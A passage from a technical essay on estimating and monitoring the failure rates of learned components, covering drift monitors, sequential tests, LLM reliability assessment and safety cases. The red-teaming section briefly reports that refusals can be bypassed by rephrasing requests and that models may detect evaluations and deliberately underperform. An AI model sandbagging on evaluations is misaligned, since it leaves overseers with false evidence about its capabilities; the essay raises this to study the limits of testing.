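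Confident errors limit how many labels these methods can save. Suppose the log has 100,000 scenes, and the detector is wrong on 500. The 2,000 scenes with low confidence contain 400 of the errors, and the other 98,000 contain 100. With 1,000 randomly chosen labels, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 0.22 percentage points. Dividing the labels equally between the two groups reduces it to 0.14, which would take about 2,400 random labels. Even the best division, with about 200 labels in the low-confidence group, is only as precise as about 3,200 random labels.

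The estimate can also look more precise than it is. If the team labels 500 of the 98,000 confident scenes, it has a 60% chance of finding no errors in them. It would then typically report an error rate of 0.40% with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, although the true rate is 0.50%.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second model's predictions for the whole log and a small random sample of human labels to correct them. Let g_j be the second model's prediction of whether the detector is wrong on scene j, and f_i the human judgement for scene i. With N unlabelled scenes and n labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

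(1/N) · Σ g_j + (1/n) · Σ (f_i − g_i)

The first term is the error rate according to the second model, and the second term is the average correction. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is biased, because the labelled sample measures that bias. When the two sets are independent, the variance is

V(g)/N + V(f − g)/n

so the method saves labels if f − g varies less than f does.

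Suppose the harbour team runs a large vision model, too slow to use on the truck, on a separate 100,000 scenes from the same winter. The team counts a predicted detector error wherever the model's answer differs from the detector's, which gives a predicted error rate of 11.0%. People also label 500 random scenes and find 60 detector errors. The large model predicted 52 of those errors, missed 8, and predicted 2 errors that weren't real. The correction is (8 − 2)/500 = 1.2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12.2%.

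The standard error is 0.64 points. The 500 labels alone would give an estimate of 12.0% with a standard error of 1.45 points. Reaching 0.64 points without the large model would take about 2,600 labels, so the model saves about 2,100 labels here.

The saving in labels disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the detector is wrong on 0.1% of scenes, and the large model correctly predicts 90% of those errors but also predicts errors on 2% of the scenes the detector gets right. The variance of f − g is then about twenty times that of f, so 500 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 25 labels would without the large model. A later version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying the predictions by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. In this example, 500 labels would then give about the same precision as 520 without the large model, a gain of only 4%.

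People could instead use the large model to choose which scenes to check. Even if they check every scene in the log where the two models disagree, about 2% of the total, and find no detector error, they still need about 2,900 labeled scenes from the rest of the log, all with no detector error, to bound the error rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence. Without the large model, they need 2,995.

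## Detecting drift and deciding what to do about it

In winter the harbour detector's miss rate rises from 0.21% to 0.48%, so the developers' figure is no longer true, even if nobody notices. A *monitor* is a procedure that compares operating data with the data behind a claim and raises an alarm when they no longer match.

### What a monitor can watch

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides the monitoring of medical AI into tests for a change in the patients and tests for a drop in the model's performance. The performance tests need labels, which are often late, expensive or missing. The harbour team could watch four kinds of data:

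| Data | A change that would show | A change that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | More wet nights | Salt on the lens |
| Image embeddings | Sleet instead of drizzle | Anything the embedding discards |
| Detector outputs | More scenes marked "obstacle" | A few new objects, confidently marked "clear" |
| Labelled failures | A higher miss rate, whatever the cause | A rise too small or too recent to appear in the labels |

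Only new labels can reveal a concept shift, such as the decision to count tarpaulins as obstacles, and only if the labellers apply the new rule.

### Eighteen encounters or 3,500

With a *sequential test*, the team can check the data after every encounter and stop at any time. To monitor the mix of conditions, the team can start with 1 and multiply it, at each encounter, by the condition's importance weight, which ranges from 0.57 for a dry day to 5 for a wet night. The team raises an alarm when the product reaches 100.

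While encounters follow the test mix, the average factor is exactly 1, so the product does not grow on average. Ville proved in 1939 that such a product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In the winter mix, its logarithm rises by an average of 0.259 per encounter, which is the KL divergence between the two mixes. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the same growth rate for tests of this kind. Since ln(100) is 4.6, the alarm comes after about 4.6/0.259, or 18, encounters.

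The same test on labelled outcomes multiplies the product by 2.31 for a miss and by 0.997 for a detection. The product's logarithm rises by 0.0013 per encounter on average, so the test takes about 3,500 encounters, including about 17 misses, to raise an alarm. A fleet of 40 trucks, each with four encounters an hour, has 18 encounters in seven minutes and 3,500 in 22 hours, but people have to check all 3,500 for misses.

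Larger increases are easier to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method. If winter raised the miss rate to 1%, about 590 labelled encounters would be enough to detect the change. Labelling encounters from a single condition can also save work. If sleet raised the wet-night miss rate from 2% to 5%, nearly doubling the overall winter rate, a test on wet nights alone would need about 280 labels, compared with about 2,800 for a test on all encounters.

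The figure of 18 is optimistic because it assumes that the team knows the winter mix in advance and that encounters are independent. A test that spreads its bets over all possible mixes needs roughly 30 encounters. Three encounters in a row on a single rainy night multiply the product by 125, which is enough for an alarm if the test has just started, even though the test mix also includes rainy nights. The team could use one randomly chosen encounter per day, but then 18 encounters take 18 days, and they may still be dependent because rain can last several days.

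The speed of an alarm also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. If the harbour stopped all work at night and in the rain, a test designed for that change would raise an alarm after about 13 encounters, even sooner than for winter, although the miss rate would have halved to 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to treat alarms about inputs as a reason to label some data, and to judge the miss rate from the labels.

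### Comparing batches of images

Unrecorded conditions may still show up in the images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, reduced images to short representations and used statistical tests to compare a batch of new images with a batch of old ones. They simulated shifts such as added noise, rotations and missing classes in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The classifier's output probabilities were the best representation overall. At a 5% false-alarm level, tests on these probabilities detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, the tests detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones.

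Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one range of angles and the new images from another. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, whose sixes slant differently.

To judge how much a shift harms a model, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. They then label the images it most confidently identifies as new, and measure the original model's accuracy on them. This needs few labels, but it can exaggerate the harm. For the harbour truck, the selected images would probably be mostly from wet nights, when the miss rate is 2%, about four times the winter average.

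### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the harbour team runs one on new data every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If the team instead repeats the test on a growing pool of data, false alarms build up more slowly because the results overlap, but random fluctuations still eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

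Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tested a standard confidence bound at the 10% level on simulated data whose average never changed. The error rate was about 10% when they checked each sequence once, but it quickly rose above that when they checked after every new observation. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study on monitoring automated judges of text, a rolling test of this kind raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

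The team could divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². The 52nd weekly test would then have a level of about 0.001%, and only a large change would trigger it. This correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between successive tests.

An *anytime-valid* test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks. A test based on the product of importance weights is one example, since Ville's bound covers all times at once. In *Who Drifted*, an anytime-valid test raised false alarms on 3% of the drift-free streams. According to *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), any sequential test with this kind of guarantee is equivalent to raising an alarm when a quantity of the same general type as this product crosses a threshold.

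But a single test that runs for months can be slow to detect a change. In the test mix, the logarithm of the product falls by about 0.21 per encounter. After 1,000 summer encounters, it would take about 840 winter ones to make up that loss and bring the product to 100. The usual remedy is to start a new test at every encounter and raise an alarm when any of them crosses the threshold.

With many overlapping tests, a false alarm will happen sooner or later, so the guarantee is instead on the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm. As Podkopaev and Ramdas explain, a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 encounters, which is less than 40 minutes for a fleet of 40 trucks. For a guarantee of about a year, the team would need a threshold of 1.4 million. This raises the average detection delay to only about 55 encounters, because the delay grows with the logarithm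 of the threshold.

### Betting against an unchanged world

*Conformal test martingales* apply the same idea without a list of conditions or a guess about the new mix. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe them as a series of bets:

1. Give each labelled input a score for how far the model's prediction was from the correct answer.
2. Calculate the share of scores so far that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
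3. Bet that the next share will be low. In one simple bet, a share p multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value.

If the data are exchangeable, the bettor has no advantage, so capital that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Each bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so an alarm set at 100 takes at least 12 inputs to trigger. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes retraining the model when the capital crosses a threshold. In one of its experiments, the capital rose to around 10^70 after the data changed.

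The bets compare new data with earlier data from the same stream, so a truck that first enters service in winter might never trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulations that the test missed a harmful shift that was present from the start. The capital also behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drifts, and the test consistently detected only sharp drifts.

*WATCH* addresses part of this problem by reweighting the earlier scores, as weighted conformal prediction does, so the test can adapt to a mild covariate shift. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If the main test raises an alarm but the input martingale does not, the likely cause is a concept shift. If the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct, the main alarm points to an extreme covariate shift, such as the first snow in the harbour.

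A shift can still be harmful after the method adapts to it. All four winter conditions occur in the harbour's test data, so the method could in principle adapt to the winter mix and raise no alarm while the miss rate more than doubles. The prediction sets would grow to keep their coverage, but this protects the truck only if the truck acts on them.

*What Changed?* (2026) also tries to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the correct output, using artificial data streams with a known change halfway through. Its anytime-valid version raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect drift. The benchmark has only ten runs per type of stream, and zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

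### When the guarantee does not apply

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only for exchangeable data, and operating data often aren't exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind on a program that continually corrects the forecasts of time-series models. At a 5% level, the monitor should have raised an alarm in about 7 of the 135 runs on real data if the data were exchangeable, but it raised one in all 135. On artificial exchangeable scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

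Some of the alarms on the real data may have been correct, since Han and Qu don't claim that those data were free of drift. But when they ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The monitor's input was the errors of a program that kept adjusting itself, and successive errors were related. False alarms could also occur in the harbour if successive encounters during a work shift happen in the same weather, or if the detector learns from its own logs.

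The program's response to the alarms did more damage than the alarms did. Each alarm made the program adapt faster, which during one difficult episode raised its error to about 12 times that of the program without a monitor. The study covers a single design, but its recommendation applies widely. It recommends running the complete system on drift-free data for as long as the system will operate, and counting the alarms, before relying on a monitor.

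### Monitoring the failure rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model has become worse, rather than whether the data have changed. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate in the original data. In operation, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the *running risk*, the average error rate since monitoring began, and update it with each new label. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the observations are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, even if the distribution keeps changing.

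In one experiment, researchers added fog of three strengths to CIFAR-10 photographs and tolerated a loss of five percentage points of coverage. Only the densest fog consistently caused a larger loss. On handwritten digits, shifting the image slightly to one side was the only corruption they tried that consistently hurt the classifier, although it looks the least serious to a person.

An average over the whole period reacts slowly to recent changes. Suppose the original harbour detector has 10,000 encounters in the test mix before winter starts, and the team tolerates a rise of 0.1 percentage points. Even if the team knew every miss rate exactly, the running risk would exceed the limit only after about 5,800 winter encounters. The team could restart the average each season, or start a new test at regular intervals.

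### Fewer labels, or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that predicts where the first makes large errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold above which most predictions of a large error are correct. In operation, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share rises significantly.

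The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs wrongly marked as errors don't become more common in operation. In the harbour, a new floodlight could break this assumption by making many scenes look difficult although the detector still handles them correctly. If the second model doesn't mark black containers as difficult, the monitor won't raise an alarm when the detector starts to miss them.

In experiments with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On natural shifts between US states and years in census data, it detected only 48% of the harmful ones, with 2% false alarms, and took an average of about 430 observations after the shift began to detect it.

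*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between plausible models, much like the critic used to bound accuracy without labels. It proves that harmless shifts rarely trigger false alarms under certain assumptions, but reports that the share of harmful shifts detected varied considerably between runs.

A small number of labels removes the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to the running risk. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones, for which a larger model predicts labels. In a test with gradually increasing image noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled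 images raised an alarm at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

The saving of 40 steps is useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, and a 1% limit would lengthen the delays. As with any prediction-powered estimate, the unlabelled images would also help less with a detector that rarely fails.

### A classifier that became worse in service

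The satellite classifier that Pinelo and colleagues deployed fell in recall from 82.7% to 66.9%, a documented case of drift. Experts reviewed about 1,100 images a day, about 19% of which contained a wave. If the whole drop had happened on the first day, a sequential test at the 1% level would have needed about 63 real waves to detect it, which is roughly 330 reviewed images or a third of a day's work.

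The harbour detector needs more than 50 times as many labels as the satellite classifier because it fails so rarely. The satellite classifier missed one wave in six when it was new, so its failures accumulate quickly. In medicine, labels often arrive late, and such a test can't raise an alarm until they do.

A monitor on the share of images with a wave could have raised an alarm after only about 37 images, because that share was far higher than in the archive. But the rise may be due only to how the review queue selects images, and it is not evidence that the model had become worse.

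### After an alarm

Before the first alarm, the team should choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Restricting where and when the trucks drive is easier to reverse than automatic retraining, which produces a new detector that needs its own evidence.

**Restrict operation.** Suppose the trucks use the later version of the detector, which passed 3,000 encounters in the developers' mix without a miss, and the team claims a miss rate of at most 0.1%. An alarm then shows that the mix is moving towards winter. The trucks must stop in any condition without tests, such as snow. For the tested conditions, the bound for differing mixes gives these results:

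| Winter operation | 95% bound from existing tests | Further failure-free tests for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 0.50% | 900 |
| No wet nights | 0.24% | about 780 |
| Daytime only | 0.22% | 550 |
| Dry days only | 0.14% | 900 |

None of the restrictions restores the claim, because each one also makes some of the 3,000 tests irrelevant. Restricting the trucks to dry days lowers the bound most, but driving in all daytime conditions needs the fewest further tests. Until the team finishes those tests, it can only claim the weaker figure or rely on another safeguard, such as a driver or the laser scanner.

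The team should label a random sample of encounters within each condition, drawn from the period after the alarm. The encounters that triggered the alarm are a biased sample because the test stops when the data look unusual. The new labels show whether the miss rates within each condition still hold. If the sampled encounters are independent and the detector misses none of them, they also count towards the further tests in the table.

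**Recomputing the bound.** Eighteen encounters can be enough to show that the mix has changed, but too few to estimate the new mix precisely. If three of them were on wet nights, the 95% interval for the wet-night share runs from 4% to 41%, and the upper end gives a bound of 1.4% on the miss rate. With 30 wet nights among 200 encounters, the interval narrows to between 10% and 21%, and the bound falls to about 0.7%. Haensel and colleagues recalculate the risk in this way before ordering any tests, because a profile can also shift towards conditions that already have enough tests.

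**Restoring or withdrawing the claim.** If the recomputed bound is at most 0.1%, the team can restore the claim for the new profile and use the new data as the monitor's reference. Changing the reference earlier would be a mistake, because the harbour monitor would compare winter data with winter data and raise no further alarms while the claim still referred to the old mix. The method in *What Changed?* resets the reference after every alarm, but that suits a system that only has to find the next change.

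If misses in the sample push the bound above 0.1%, the team has to withdraw or weaken the claim. It also has to do this after a concept shift, at least until people have judged the old test outputs again.

The harbour team knows without an alarm that winter is coming, so it can calculate the winter bound in summer, run the 900 further tests before the season starts, and set the monitor to detect departures from the expected winter mix.

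## Applying the method to large language models

A large language model generates text in reply to requests, which range from rewriting an email to planning a chemical experiment. A pfd for a language model still needs demands, an oracle and a profile, but all three are harder to define than for the harbour detector. The detector has two possible answers per encounter, and an observer can check whether there was an obstacle, whereas an open-ended request may have many acceptable answers, or none that two readers agree on.

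### What counts as one demand

Zhao uses a customer-support assistant as an example and counts a whole conversation as one demand, though settling a billing dispute may take six messages. A conversation ends with an answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a limit on the number of messages. The assessor has to decide in advance whether a handover counts as a success. Treating each message as a separate test would repeat the mistake of counting video frames, because an error in the second message often leads to another in the third.

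Published results can leave it unclear whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but four is the number of prompts, not responses. Users receive responses, and the failure rate per response can't be calculated from the published numbers.

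### Graded failures and unreliable judges

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows how much depends on the definition of failure. The study sent 90 safety-related prompts to several models 100 times each and had a judge label every answer. Two small models compare as follows:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
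|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Also other answers that should have been refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gibberish in reply to a dangerous request harms nobody, so it need not count as a failure in a safety claim, but gibberish does count as one in a claim about customer service. It is also unclear whether avoiding a question should count as a failure. Zhao cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of the errors.

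Assessors often use another language model as the oracle, since people can't read thousands of conversations. These judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from their own model. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 1%, the judge reports 2.78%. The formula for label shift recovers the true rate:

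(2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 1%

But if the judge actually flags 1% of good answers, the same report implies a failure rate of 2.3%, and if it flags 2.78%, the model may never fail. People would have to check about 12,000 good answers to measure the false-flag rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. With that many human labels, the assessor could estimate the failure rate without the judge. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because their agreement can't reveal a bias they share.

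### Random answers and different wordings

Most services choose each next word partly at random, so a model can answer a request correctly once and fail on the same request the next time. In the sum that defines the pfd, I(x) therefore becomes the probability of failing on request x, anywhere from 0 to 1. The *temperature* setting controls the randomness, and at zero the program should always pick the most likely word.

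In Broadwater's calibration runs, one model failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. The failures at zero don't by themselves show randomness, since the model could be failing every time on the same few prompts. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures in the repeated runs than in a standard test with three tries per prompt, which is better evidence of randomness. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three tries.

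Repeating prompts helps find intermittent failures but is an inefficient way to estimate a pfd. If half of the variance in outcomes lies between prompts, repeating each prompt 100 times gives a design effect of 50.5, so 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are equivalent to about 180 independent tests.

Repeating one prompt also doesn't cover the different ways users phrase the same request. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of prompts and saw one model's accuracy differ by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution to the profile, which describes how often the users in question phrase each demand in each way. It serves the same purpose as small changes within a cell did for images. Estimating it requires data on which formats users type, which the accuracy differences don't provide.

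### Conversation history

If a model's input includes the earlier conversation, one misinterpretation can affect every later response. Suppose that after each request there is a 1% chance that the model will misinterpret the user for the rest of the session, and that this raises its failure rate from 1% to 50%. A benchmark that starts a new session for every request will measure a 1% failure rate, but the twentieth request in a real session fails 9.5% of the time.

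*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) proposes a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that a conversation moves between unobserved states, each with its own failure rate, and infers the states from the sequence of successes and failures. Salako and Zhao's dependence model uses only the previous outcome, so it can't distinguish a session that has recovered from one that is still prone to failure but happened to produce one good answer.

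### HIP-LLM: tasks within domains

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced HIP-LLM, the first formal reliability assessment of this kind for language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. A task may take several prompts, but each task starts in a fresh session, so the method doesn't cover the effects of memory between tasks.

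HIP-LLM divides use into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It treats domains as independent, so failures in coding don't change the estimate for reasoning. Subdomains share a prior with two unknowns, the domain's expected success rate μ and the strength ν of that expectation, measured in imaginary tasks. If a model succeeds on C of N tasks in a subdomain, its estimated success rate for given μ and ν is

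(C + μν) / (N + ν)

With μ = 85% and ν = 50, six successes in ten tasks give an estimate of 81%, and 600 in 1,000 give 61%. Estimates from small test sets therefore depend heavily on results from the rest of the domain. This makes them more stable, but optimistic for a subdomain weaker than its neighbours.

The assessor doesn't know μ or ν either, so HIP-LLM gives each a probability distribution. The assessor sets a range for each of the four parameters of these distributions, which produces a range of posterior distributions. This range is narrower than worst-case priors would give, because HIP-LLM varies the parameters but keeps the same types of distribution. The parameter ranges can also include priors that contradict the assessor's belief. To express a belief that μ is between 80% and 90%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let one parameter run from 8 to 18 and the other from 2 to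 4, but the combination of 8 and 4 gives μ an average of 67%, well below 80%.

Finally, the method weights the subdomains and domains by their frequency in use. The tests included two reading-comprehension sets, one with yes/no questions and one with multiple-choice questions from school exams. The last two columns are plain weighted averages of the scores:

| Model | Yes/no set | Exam set | 90% yes/no, 10% exam | 10% yes/no, 90% exam |
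|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 88% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 88% | 86% |

The four models are practically equal for someone who mostly asks yes/no questions, but GPT-4o is 24 points worse than GPT-4o-mini for someone who mostly asks exam questions. If we take the scores as exact, GPT-4o's chance of completing ten tasks in a row is 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second. It is strange that GPT-4o scored so much lower on the exam set, and the cause may be the format of its answers or the scoring. Either way, the assumption that performance in one subdomain predicts performance in another looks weak here.

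Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the profile weights in these experiments in proportion to the sizes of the test sets, not by measuring use. They acknowledge that a real deployment would need better data.

### Reliability for a stated user

Zhao takes these results to support the view that reliability depends on the user and the use as well as the model. Users can differ in their requirements as well as their requests, and a blunt email that one person finds efficient may be unacceptable to another. The people who judge the answers may also differ from the people the service is for, so a reliability claim should identify both groups.

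In Zhao's billing example, the operator accepts a particular version of the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. Serious failures include wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account data and falsely telling a customer that the dispute is settled. The estimate is 1.8% but the bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%. These hypothetical figures match about 12 failures in 670 independent conversations. At the same failure rate, it would take about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

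Zhao presents a research agenda whose parts nobody has tested together. The agenda also leaves out systems that act through tools, where the model's actions change the conditions it then operates under.

### Several models voting

Developers often combine several *agents*, language models with separate jobs in one workflow, hoping that more agents will make the system more reliable. Tunctürk and colleagues tested this on the step in their chemical pipeline that reads hazard statements from an official web page. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps each statement that at least two report. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. The declared profile assigns 20% of demands to substances with one hazard statement and 80% to substances with several.

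They estimated each model's failure probability as in HIP-LLM and combined the results with a model of the voting. If the voting step fails with probability v and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)·Φ

No number of extra models can bring this below v.

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
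| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from the voted answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected the system against its weakest member, but it did not clearly beat the best model alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The calculated range assumes that the voting step fails once in 1,000 demands. If it failed on 5% of demands, the system's range would be 8.3% to 10.8%, which is not a clear improvement on Gemini. The only wrong vote came after a server error removed one model's answer, and the remaining two had to agree.

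The ranges are too narrow because ten readings of one page aren't ten independent demands. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the range became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote, so the data aren't enough to distinguish the two. Uncertainty about the profile had less effect. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the vote's range only from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

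Their check on shared failures misses the possibility that only the two weaker models fail on the same inputs. It assumes that a common cause defeats all three models at once, and limits the probability of this to the failure rate of the best model, which is close to zero. If Qwen failed whenever Gemini did, the vote would fail at least as often as Gemini alone. The two never failed together in the experiment, but this is weak evidence because Gemini's failures all came from one substance.

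### What a clean red-team result supports

In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur asks how much finding no harmful output should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either a fraction p of prompts or half that fraction. Finding none on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, favours the lower rate by a factor of 14 if p is 1%, but only by 1.3 if p is 0.1%. For the rarest and most serious harms, even 100,000 prompts may not be enough. Skilled testers can do better. If their campaign nearly always breaks an unsafe model and rarely breaks a safe one, a single failed campaign is informative. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

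Comparing two models takes even more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, but the largest of the eight collections Kaur examined has 2,100.

A large sample doesn't help if its prompts are unlike those in use. Kaur compared two red-team collections with 9,089 real user queries and found that the red-team prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The red-team prompts may still be good tests for misuse if they resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Attackers also adapt to a model's defences, so Zhao argues that a security claim needs worst-case reasoning as well as an operational profile.

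Results may also fail to generalise beyond the tested wording. A model may refuse a request but comply when it is put in the past tense, in another language or in a role play. Testing on a random held-out part of the same collection doesn't reveal this. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a random split can leave the same artefact in both the training and test data. If a model can tell tests from real use, we also can't assume that it fails alike in both. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A clean result is then weaker evidence than its sample size suggests.

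### Certificates within a stated domain

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A statistical test would then certify or reject the system. The test makes random small changes to each input and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these values to estimate the probability of a failure.

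For language models, the normal distribution often fits badly when the changes are random typing errors. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were about 94%. That is accurate enough for a model that fails 6% of the time, but it is weak evidence about very rare failures, which depend on the far tail of the distribution. Levy and Perl suggest switching to a related kind of change that the distribution fits well, such as replacing words with similar ones. The certificate would then cover word substitutions but not typing errors.

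Their worked example, an emergency-braking camera, has no measured results. They use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and propose to calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2 × 10^18 samples. The certificate also does not cover inputs outside the stated domain.

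### Does open-ended use have a profile?

Sceptics argue that a general assistant has no stable input distribution to sample from. People invent new uses, change their requests as they learn what the model can do, and move on when a new version appears. Levy and Perl argue that no finite test set can guarantee behaviour across an unbounded space of real conditions. Kaur similarly argues that a failure-free test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that links test prompts to real ones.

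Zhao responds by narrowing the claim. A billing assistant meets a limited range of requests, and its operator can log them, estimate how often the common ones occur, and collect extra examples of rare but serious ones. Where the frequencies are uncertain, the assessor can use ranges instead of single estimates, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. Zhao concedes that such logs are incomplete, because some groups of users are small, privacy rules limit what the operator can keep, and only some customers leave feedback.

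The operator can estimate part of the disagreement from the log. By a rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next conversation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log, divided by the number of conversations logged. If a billing service has logged 10,000 conversations and 150 kinds of dispute occur once each, about 1.5% of future conversations will be of new kinds. If the assistant might fail on all of them, they take up more than half of the 2.5% that Zhao's example allows. If a general assistant's log of the same size had 3,000 such kinds, the share would be 30%, and no useful bound would be possible.

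The rule assumes that use stays the same after the operator collects the log, which the sceptic doubts. The operator can test this assumption by using the January log to predict the share of new kinds in February. If the share is 1.5%, as predicted, the profile is stable enough for a claim that the operator renews regularly. If it is 10%, the sceptic is right about that service.

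## Stating the claim in a safety case and checking it

A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British nuclear regulation requires one. A failure-rate claim for a learned component is one part of such a case. The people who rely on the claim may never have seen the tests, so it has to state everything its figure depends on.

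### The harbour claim in full

Suppose it is October 2026 and the harbour team needs a claim for the coming winter. The later version of the detector has passed 3,000 encounters in the developers' mix without a miss. According to the weather archive, the share of encounters on wet nights would have ranged from 11% to 19% over the last ten winters.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Obstacle detector, release 2.0, with the same camera, lens and image settings as in the tests |
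| Demand | One encounter, from the moment an obstacle enters the truck's path until the truck stops or the path is clear |
| Failure | The detector has not reported the obstacle when the truck reaches its stopping distance (false alarms are excluded) |
| Oracle | Two people label each recording without seeing the detector's output |
| Profile | December 2026 to February 2027: 40% dry days, 20% wet days, 25% dry nights, 15% wet nights; estimated in October 2026 from weather records and the shift plan |
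| Evidence | No misses in 2,100 tests on dry days, 450 on wet days, 360 on dry nights and 90 on wet nights |
| Bound and confidence | At most 0.50% of encounters end in a miss (95% upper confidence bound); 0.63% if wet nights reach 19% |
| Assumptions | The tests are independent; miss rates within each condition are the same in winter as in the tests; the labellers found every miss |
| The claim lapses if | The release, camera or settings change; the season ends; wet nights exceed the stated share; snow or fog arrives; the harbour redefines "obstacle"; labelled samples from operation contradict the bound |

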